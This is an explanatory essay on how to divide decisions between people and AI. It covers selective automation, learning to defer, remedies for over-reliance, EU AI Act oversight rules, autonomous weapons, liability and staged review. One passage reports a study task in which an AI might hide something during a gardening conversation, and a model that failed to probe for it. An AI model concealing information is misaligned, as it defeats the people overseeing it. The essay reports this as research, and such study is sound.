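Being in the car can give a much better view than video does. In the Tempe videos, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. When police tested visibility at the same time of night, an officer driving the same car could see a person in similar clothes from 637 feet away, almost ten seconds' travel at 44 mph. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there, so an ordinary driver would not have noticed her from as far away. But NTSB investigators also found the road much easier to see in person than on the recording.

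The operator in Tempe had that view, had been trained, and was at physical risk herself, but she still took her eyes off the road. The risk may have felt small because the car had handled the same route dozens of times. It was also much smaller for the operator, who was unhurt, than for Herzberg. A stake in the outcome can improve someone's judgement only if they are paying attention.

A remote agent is not at physical risk and has a poorer view than a driver in the car, but gets a specific question when an answer is useful, instead of watching for hours for something that rarely happens. However, the agent depends on the software to detect its own uncertainty. If the cars on Route 101 misclassified the closure with high confidence, they would not have sent a request for help, whereas an attentive driver would have seen the cones and braked.

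Waymo could ask remote staff to watch every freeway journey instead of waiting for questions. At one person per car, that would take thousands of people, who would soon face the same monotony as the drivers in Greenlee and colleagues' simulator. It would probably help more if the software sent staff a question whenever it detected cones, road workers or a police car on a freeway, even when its confidence in its plan was high. Staff would then have to answer many unnecessary questions, and might start approving the car's plan without looking closely.

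## Ways to divide the decisions between people and AI

Waymo's software determines when to ask staff for help, so its engineers have to choose which situations trigger a request and what staff then see. A hospital that wants AI to read some of its scans has to make the same two choices. In selective automation, the AI handles only the cases where its confidence is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how well people would do on the same cases.

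### Comparing people and AI at each level of confidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to measure this and tested it on fact-checking. The figures here come from their revised version of August 2026. An AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. It is calibrated, so 95 per cent of the statements it rates at 0.95 are true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise, and its chance of being right is

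max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

This is 95 per cent when *x* is 0.95, and also when *x* is 0.05, because the AI then answers "false".

*V*(*x*) is the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing the AI's probability *x*. The person should decide if *V*(*x*) is higher than max(*x*, 1 − *x*), which is the AI's own chance of being right, and the AI should decide if it is lower. If people who see 0.95 are right only 88 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the AI should decide, because asking a person would lower accuracy by 7 points. If people who see 0.6 are right 70 per cent of the time, they should decide, because the AI alone would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

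If *V*(*x*) is below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), people must be combining the AI's information with their own incorrectly, since they could have matched the AI by copying its answer.

To estimate *V*(*x*), Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a Wikipedia-based database, and about two-thirds were true. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and learned the truth after every statement.

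People who saw the AI's probability were right 73.5 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73.3 per cent, but they did well on different statements. When the AI's probability favoured neither answer (*x* = 0.5), people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better to copy the AI.

### Five policies

The economists used these results to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested the policies on new participants. The last column shows how long people spent per statement, counting zero time for statements the AI decided.

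| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
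| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without AI, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people.

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either. The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and took less than half as much human time as having people decide every statement. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.44), and took them longer. The AI is unsure about those statements, so people learn little from its probability.

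A better way of combining the AI's probability with the person's answer would not have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical rule using both would have reached 75.3 per cent.

They also considered hiding some of the AI's information to make people try harder, as the model by Athey and colleagues suggests an employer might. People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was uncertain. Even so, more exact information made them more accurate. They were right about 73 per cent of the time when they saw a probability of 0.24 and 79 per cent when they saw 0.81, an average of 76 per cent. If the AI had instead shown a single figure near 0.5 in both cases, they would have been right only about 62 per cent of the time.

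### What a stronger AI leaves for people

Because *V*(*x*) describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could reuse it to estimate the best policy for a newer AI without running another experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, judged 86.4 per cent of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best policy would send 13.9 per cent of the statements to people and raise accuracy only slightly, to 86.7 per cent. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83 per cent.

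Even the 13.9 per cent may be too high. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors and found that the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol is therefore probably more accurate than these figures suggest, and its confidence is probably justified more often.

The result may not carry over to work that requires someone to be present. The participants were lay people, and both they and Sol could look up facts on the web. A nurse who feels that a patient's hand is cold has evidence that a web search can't provide, so *V*(*x*) might stay above the AI's accuracy even when the AI is fairly confident. A hospital could check this by recording how often nurses who had seen the AI's risk estimate were right about the patient.

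It would have to adapt the method because counting right answers treats all errors as equally bad. An AI that gives a patient a 5 per cent chance of cancer is right 95 per cent of the time if it answers "no cancer", but few doctors would send that patient home without further tests. The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That was nearly true here because people's judgements overlapped little with the AI's, but it is less likely to be true of a radiologist looking at the same image as the AI.

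### Learning to defer

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have built classifiers that give no answer when their confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that such a classifier doesn't account for how accurate the person answering instead will be. An AI that is only 60 per cent confident should still decide if the person is right about such cases half the time. They proposed learning to defer, which trains the AI to make the whole system accurate, including the decisions it passes to a person. The AI can then be trained to do well on the cases that people find hard.

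In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that chooses whether the classifier or the expert should give it. Ideally, the rejector defers to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. It learns when to defer from a sample of the expert's past decisions.

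In 2023, researchers at Google applied the idea to medical images with CoDoC, an add-on to an existing AI that does not use the images themselves (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). Training it requires the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each of a few hundred past cases. CoDoC learns the range of scores in which clinicians do better than the AI, typically the middle range, and sends them new cases that fall within it. On a set of British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25 per cent compared with common ways of working, without missing more cancers.

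Google tested CoDoC only on past cases, whereas the MASAI trial sorted the mammograms of women who were being screened. Like the earlier calculation for chest X-rays, CoDoC's results depend on the assumption that clinicians would read the same way if they received only the hard cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that such assumptions can fail. People's unaided accuracy would have predicted 61 per cent accuracy after they saw a rough probability that was low, but the actual figure was 73 per cent.

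### Combining ratings by confidence

Two studies have tested a simple version of selective automation on current language models. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google DeepMind checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. An AI searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of ratings that matched the most common one. The AI rated 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority answer of several lay raters.

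The AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less on 280 of the sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the raters 71.3 per cent. Using the raters' answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. When the raters also saw evidence that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. The researchers chose the cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

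*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from combining people and AI on harder questions about expert knowledge, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer of lay raters was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best method of combining their answers by confidence reached 69.3 per cent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even a perfect choice between their answers would have reached about 78 per cent.

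The low-confidence cases explain the difference between the two studies. Gemini's fact-checker did worse than people when it was unsure. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7 per cent of the time, while unaided people were right only 28.4 per cent of the time, so handing those questions to people would usually have lowered accuracy. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

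Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions where the AI's own answer was right. Where the AI was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but accuracy did not fall on those questions, so there is little sign that the suggestions led people to abandon right answers. The suggestions did not clearly help people find the AI's mistakes, and people tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

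In another condition, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This helped with long texts and factual searches, but not with detecting deception. When given a conversation in which an AI might be hiding something while it discussed gardening, GPT-5-mini produced questions about gardening and none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously.

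### Remedies for over-reliance

When people still make some of the decisions and see the AI's advice, an organisation can try to help them use that advice better. The main ways to do this address different failures, and some take much more of people's time than others.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Not knowing why the AI gave its answer | Extra reading on every case |
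| Uncertainty displays | Giving weak advice the same weight as strong advice | A glance on every case |
| Nudges | Accepting wrong advice without checking it | A glance, plus any checking that follows |
| Training with feedback | Misjudging one's own accuracy or the AI's | Hours of practice |
| Planted test errors | Losing attention because real errors are rare | A few extra cases per shift |
| Monitoring by the organisation | Failing to notice gradual changes in the AI or the person | Little for the user, more for the organisation |

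**Explanations** of an AI's reasoning may not help people find the flaws in it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

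Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a later study of skin diagnosis, found the same problem among lay people. Explanations raised their accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If those figures are percentage points, explanations help on average only when the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. Doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but they too deferred to it more if they saw its answer before forming their own, which gives some support to cognitive forcing.

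AI explanations can help professionals, though perhaps by making correct advice more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 19.2). A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5 points, and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but both of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

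Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, but their figures give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4 per cent of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6 per cent. With the list of five, they chose its wrong first suggestion 80 per cent of the time. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it did not. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. The reasoning was also about 190 words long, compared with 63 for the short answer, adding roughly half a minute of reading per case.

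Jain and colleagues got better results by leaving out the AI's opinion. They tested nine kinds of help on sentences the AI was unsure about. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the AI was right (79.3 per cent correct against 71.3) and about as well when it was wrong (64 per cent against 61.5).

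After more practice, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. An organisation that tests a design on beginners would therefore need to test it again once they have experience.

**Uncertainty displays** can be simple. In the fact-checking experiment, people did as well with three rough probabilities as with exact ones, so a red, yellow or green light might be enough. But a display doesn't ensure that people discount weak advice. Jain and colleagues' raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence together, even though its confidence in its verdicts on those sentences never exceeded 62 per cent.

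**Nudges** are small prompts that leave people free to choose. Qazi's team had found that doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. The team then tested a nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three cases the advice contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

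The improvement may come less from the nudge itself than from the information in it. Qazi and colleagues based each traffic light on the average rating of three other language models, so the doctors in effect got three more opinions. If those models can detect a wrong answer, a hospital could use them to correct the advice before a doctor sees it. The models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because different models can make the same mistakes. A comparison group given a reminder to check the advice, without the ratings, would show how much the nudge itself contributes.

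**Training with feedback** has to address the mistake people make. The radiologists in Agarwal and Moehring's earlier experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight. The fact-checkers gave it nearly the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the slight neglect of the AI would add only 0.1.

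Feedback alone may not be enough. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after each of 30 or 40 statements and got faster, but hardly more accurate. They might have learned more from a summary of their record, such as "when you were certain, you were wrong one time in five", than from individual results.

**Planted test errors** are used in airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then reports whether the screener caught them. A hospital could similarly show a radiologist an occasional wrong AI answer on an old scan with a known diagnosis. Two tests for every 100 scans would add about 2 per cent to the reading work.

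Frequent harmless tests make failures common enough to learn from. The driver in the earlier example, who looks away a third of the time, would miss a real mistake by the car only about once in 3,000 hours. If the car also ran a harmless test every hour, such as showing a symbol on the windscreen that the driver had to acknowledge, the driver would fail a test about every three hours.

The experiments by Schlicker, Qazi and their colleagues used wrong advice to measure over-reliance, so they don't show whether regular tests would reduce it. People might learn to recognise the tests, or see so many wrong answers that they start rejecting right ones. The hospital also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a patient's record.

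**Monitoring by the organisation** can reveal changes that no individual would notice. Suppose 20 doctors each read 30 scans a day and normally disagree with the AI about 20 per cent of them. If the AI gets worse and the disagreement rate rises to 25 per cent, each doctor disagrees with it one or two more times a day, which is within ordinary variation. Across the hospital, disagreements rise from 120 to 150 a day, an increase that chance would produce only about once in 1,000 days.

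But the count works only if doctors record their own opinion before they see the AI's. A doctor who accepts the AI's answers never disagrees with it, so over-reliance would hide the problem the hospital is looking for.

A rise in disagreements also doesn't show whether the AI or the doctors have got worse. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, whose specificity fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Most systems that learn to defer assume that a person's accuracy never changes. Mou and colleagues built one that tracks whether a person's recent answers were right and sends them fewer cases when their accuracy drops. It beat standard methods on three tasks, though the experts were simulated. In a hospital, the true diagnosis may arrive weeks later, too late for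 the system to detect that a radiologist was tired that day.

Selective automation makes monitoring even harder, because nobody sees the cases that the AI decides. One solution is to have people recheck a random sample. If the AI decides 1,000 cases a day, rechecking 2 per cent means 100 extra readings in a five-day week. Those readings would include about one error if the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and about five if it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A sample of that size is enough to notice a general decline in accuracy, but 100 randomly chosen mammograms that the AI had cleared would almost never include a missed cancer. A screening programme would have to check far more of them, or wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next.

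## Laws that require human oversight, and who is blamed for errors

These remedies are voluntary, but some laws require organisations to have a person oversee the AI. One of the most detailed requirements is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, policing and border control.

### What Article 14 requires

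The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to reverse or ignore its output, choose not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it safely with a button or something similar.

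Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires the supplier to enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely on the system automatically or too much. But Qazi's experiment with doctors trained to use AI showed that people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it.

It is also hard to check whether a company has complied. An inspector can press a stop button to see if it works, but can't see whether an overseer is aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests do not easily handle such requirements. Planting errors would test overseers more directly, but Article 14 does not set a pass mark for such a test.

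The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

The value of a second person depends on how independent the two are. Suppose each confirms 20 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only about four. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, they will both confirm all 20, and the second check adds nothing. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

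None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

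### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people have not shown. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including an early draft of the AI Act, and found three approaches to oversight.

| What the policy does | Documents | Green's objection |
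|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An organisation can avoid the rule by having someone rubber-stamp the output |
| Stresses that people may use their discretion | 14 | People often override the machine in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and what they suggest either doesn't help or is very hard to achieve |

He cites evidence of both over-reliance and harmful overrides. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

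Green's second objection is that requiring oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. His main example is a Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*. The state's supreme court had doubts about a tool that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, since a tool that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve one. He argues that if the court didn't trust the tool, it should have barred judges from using it in sentencing.

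Green's evidence only partly supports the first objection. It shows that lawmakers shouldn't assume that oversight will work, but not that it always fails. He also cites a study of a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The second objection doesn't depend on how good the overseers are. Even perfect oversight would not justify a system that violates people's rights when it works as intended, and might make such a system harder to oppose.

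### Proving that oversight works first

Green would require government agencies to show that an algorithm suits an important decision before they use it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, suitability would depend on how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much the decision requires someone to weigh individual circumstances.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
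|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would publish the results and could start using the algorithm only after the public or an elected body had approved. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The agency would then have to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

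Continued monitoring matters because early tests can mislead. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, evidence that helped people at first no longer helped them once they had more practice. Testing whether oversight works is also expensive, and a small agency might give up on a useful tool because it couldn't afford the study. But without that study, the agency has little basis for promising the public that its oversight works.

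### Oversight for reasons other than accuracy

One reply to Green is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. It gives people someone to appeal to. Suppose an algorithm stops a man's benefits because he missed an appointment, but he was in hospital at the time. Someone has to be able to hear this and restore the payments. Oversight may also protect dignity, since many people find it dehumanising to be judged by a machine. And it can provide accountability, because an official can be made to explain and answer for the decision.

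These are good reasons to have a person involved, but they don't all require the same arrangement. An appeal needs an official with the time to listen and the power to change the decision. Someone who approves hundreds of outputs a day has no time to listen, and does little for the dignity of people they never hear from. Green adds that a right to appeal puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know they can appeal or can't afford to. Holding an official accountable is fair only if they had real control over the outcome.

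### Meaningful human control over weapons

A central question in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, has been how much human control is enough. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) asked the British government to commit to such control over every attack. Ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence document had described letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and one that could be legal.

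A later paper, Article 36 (2016), starts from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The other is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The paper lists four things that control requires:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
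- accurate information about the goal, the weapon and the place where it will operate
- human judgement at the right time, with a chance to intervene later
- accountability, both for the commander and for those who make and maintain the system

The second and third requirements limit how long a weapon can operate alone and over how large an area. Suppose a commander checks a road, sees only military trucks and launches a weapon that attacks large vehicles. If it strikes within a minute, the commander's information is probably still accurate. If it circles for three hours, a school bus may arrive that the commander could not have known about. The commander launched the weapon in both cases, but had much less control over what it hit in the second.

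Article 36 also ties control to "attacks" because the laws of war require people to judge the legality of each one. If a commander could treat a month-long campaign by a swarm of drones as a single attack, one approval might cover hundreds of strikes that nobody had judged individually. But UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without the words "over individual attacks". People could then agree on the phrase while disagreeing about whether it applied to each attack, to the weapon as a whole or only to some of its functions.

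Countries still have no treaty on autonomous weapons. A conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have joined, ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that countries will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that support or are open to a binding agreement, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block one.

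The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers AI weapons. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently are already in use in a few conflict zones.

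### The moral crumple zone

In her article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The1 term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisations behind it, at the expense of the nearest person.

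Green describes a case that fits this pattern, in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies that made the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

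Only four of every 100 matches from the system would be right. A detective who recognised 95 per cent of the false matches would still accept about five of them, and so would pursue more wrong suspects than right ones. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to rely on detectives to catch nearly every mistake.

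Sometimes the person blamed is at least partly at fault. The safety driver in the Tempe crash was watching television, but prosecutors charged her and not Uber, which had designed the job and supervised it badly. In such cases, it helps to ask what each party could have done to prevent the harm. A driver can watch the road, but only the company can decide whether the car warns her in time.

### What juries may teach doctors

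Doctors also risk being blamed for decisions they share with AI, which may affect whether they follow its advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a study in the journal *NEJM AI* that gave mock jurors two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

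When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9 per cent of the time in the first case and 78.7 per cent in the second. They did so less often when the AI, like the radiologist, had found nothing wrong. The radiologist made the same mistake either way, so the AI's finding changed how negligent the radiologist seemed.

It may be partly reasonable for jurors to judge doctors more harshly for dismissing a correct AI warning, since a doctor who has been warned should look again. But jurors hear only about the warnings that turned out to be right. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 50 false alarms won't be sued over them, and gets no credit for them if she wrongly dismisses the fifty-first. Telling jurors about the AI's error rate made them less likely to rule against the doctor, perhaps because it reminded them that many alarms are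 false.

Fear of a lawsuit could lead doctors to rely too much on AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an unnecessary follow-up scan does $1,000 worth of harm, including its cost and the patient's anxiety, and a missed cancer does $49,000 worth. A doctor should order the scan when the chance of cancer is above 2 per cent, because 0.02 × $49,000 equals 0.98 × $1,000. Now suppose that missing a cancer the AI had flagged would cost the doctor another $51,000 in legal trouble. The doctor's own threshold for flagged patients falls to about 1 per cent. A flagged patient with a 1.5 per cent chance of cancer then gets a scan that does more harm than good on average, even though the doctor estimated the risk correctly.

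The same incentive can discourage doctors from reporting a finding when the AI finds nothing. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow might leave it out of the report, reasoning that if it turns out to be cancer, a jury will be more forgiving because the AI missed it too. In both cases, agreeing with the AI is legally safer than disagreeing with it, which undermines the purpose of having a doctor check for its errors.

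It is unclear how strong these incentives are in practice. Mock jurors may not behave like real ones, and courts have decided few cases about AI and malpractice. But doctors can change what they do without losing in court, and Michael Bernstein, who led the study, worries that they will order more scans just to protect themselves. His team has also found that doctors could reduce their legal risk by double-checking the AI's results, if they have time.

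Doctors' organisations want to shift some of the liability for AI errors away from doctors. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim cites, found that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than the companies that sell AI, the hospitals that adopt it or the regulators. The American Medical Association has proposed dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The proposal also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who pays when someone sues. In November the association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*).

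Shielding doctors completely from liability for following the AI would give them less reason to check it, much as the workers in Athey and colleagues' model try less when the AI will probably decide anyway. It would make more sense to hold doctors liable for the checks they had the time and information to make, and to hold developers and hospitals liable for faults that no doctor could reasonably have caught.

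### Review that loosens in stages

Regulators can choose a level of oversight between having a doctor check every decision and having nobody check. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the pilot's stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

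| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The risks are limited because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Reviewing a prescription afterwards would be much riskier for a drug that could do serious harm with the first dose.

The early stages are more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will affect at least one of the first 100 patients, and a 99 per cent chance that it will affect at least one of the first 500. If it makes such a mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chances fall to about 10 and 39 per cent. The physician must also recognise the mistake, which may become less likely after a long run of correct prescriptions.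 Utah could plant errors to check whether physicians still catch them.

Utah's approach shares Green's idea that an AI should earn its independence, but its stages depend on how many patients the AI has treated. A stricter version would also require a low enough error rate before each step and return to full review if errors rose. It would need to specify who is liable at each stage, because it is fair to hold a physician responsible for a prescription they approved, but not for one that never appeared in the weekly sample.
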